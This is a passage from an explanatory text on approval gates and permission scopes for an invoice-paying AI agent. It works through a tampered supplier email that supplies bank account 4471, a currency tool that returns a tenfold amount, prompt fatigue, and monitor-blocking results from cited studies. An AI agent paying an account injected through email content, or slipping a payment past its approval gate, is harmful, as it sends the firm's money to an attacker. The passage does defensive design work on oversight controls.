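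The currency tool multiplies £1,840 by a rate of 1.15 and returns €2,116. The result is untrusted because the £1,840 came from the email, and the rate may also come from an outside service. Asking for a rate changes nothing and reveals only which currencies interest the firm, so it needs no approval. A tool that buys the euros moves money, and the user's approval of the supplier payment shouldn't cover it unless the card listed the purchase.

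The order of the steps affects how many times the gate has to prompt the user. If the user approves a payment of £1,840 before the agent converts it to euros, the approved descriptor doesn't match a call for €2,116, and the gate has to prompt the user again. If the agent does the lookup and the conversion first, one prompt can cover the exact final call.

The next table compares the five scopes under two faults: the subagent returns the account from the email, or the currency tool misplaces a decimal point and returns €21,160.

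| Scope of the approval | The subagent returns 4471 | The tool returns €21,160 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call, after both steps | The user sees 4471 and can refuse | The user sees the amount and can refuse |
| Value and tool | The user sees 4471 the first time; later payments can reuse it | The user sees the amount, perhaps without the account |
| Account on file, at most €2,200 | The rule blocks it | The rule blocks it |
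| Whole plan, approved before both steps | The money goes to 4471, unless the plan requires the account on file | The money goes out, unless the plan sets a limit |
| Standing grant for `pay` | The money goes to 4471 | The money goes out |

The pattern with limits is the only scope that stops both faults without relying on the user to notice them. It would still let a wrong rate through if the result stayed below the limit, so Northwind could receive €2,200 instead of €2,116.

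### Narrow approvals and the number of requests

Suppose the firm pays 40 invoices a month, each with a lookup, a conversion and a payment, and two of the suppliers have changed their bank details:

```
approve every call                             120 questions
approve every payment                           40 questions
approve the pattern once, then exceptions        3 questions
approve `pay` once for everything                1 question
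```

People who answer many prompts catch fewer bad requests, so the narrowest scope may not be the safest. A user who gets three prompts a month has time to telephone both suppliers, but the same user is more likely to approve by habit when there are 120, most of them about harmless lookups. Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested had this problem. They relied on frequent prompts, and often the only alternative was a model that approved actions with little control by the user.

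A broad approval makes each mistake more expensive. Wrongly approving one exact payment costs €2,116. A standing grant for `pay` has no limit, and the pattern allows any number of payments below €2,200, so the pattern also needs a cap on the monthly total and a rule that the firm pays each invoice only once.

The pattern works because software can check its conditions, such as whether an account is on file and whether an amount is below the limit. Asking a person about those facts adds little. But no field of the call shows whether Northwind has really changed banks, so that payment should need approval as an exact call, even if the pattern covers many others. Commands whose further effects nobody can predict, such as a script that someone else can edit, should also need approval as exact calls.

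Designers can also reduce how often an agent asks for approval, without widening any approval, by showing it only the actions it is currently permitted to take. In a small test by Santos-Grueiro, the monitor had to block 84 proposals when the agent could see every possible action and 67 when it saw only the currently permitted ones. No forbidden action ran in either case. If the invoice agent never sees an option to pay an account that isn't on file, it has less reason to request that payment.
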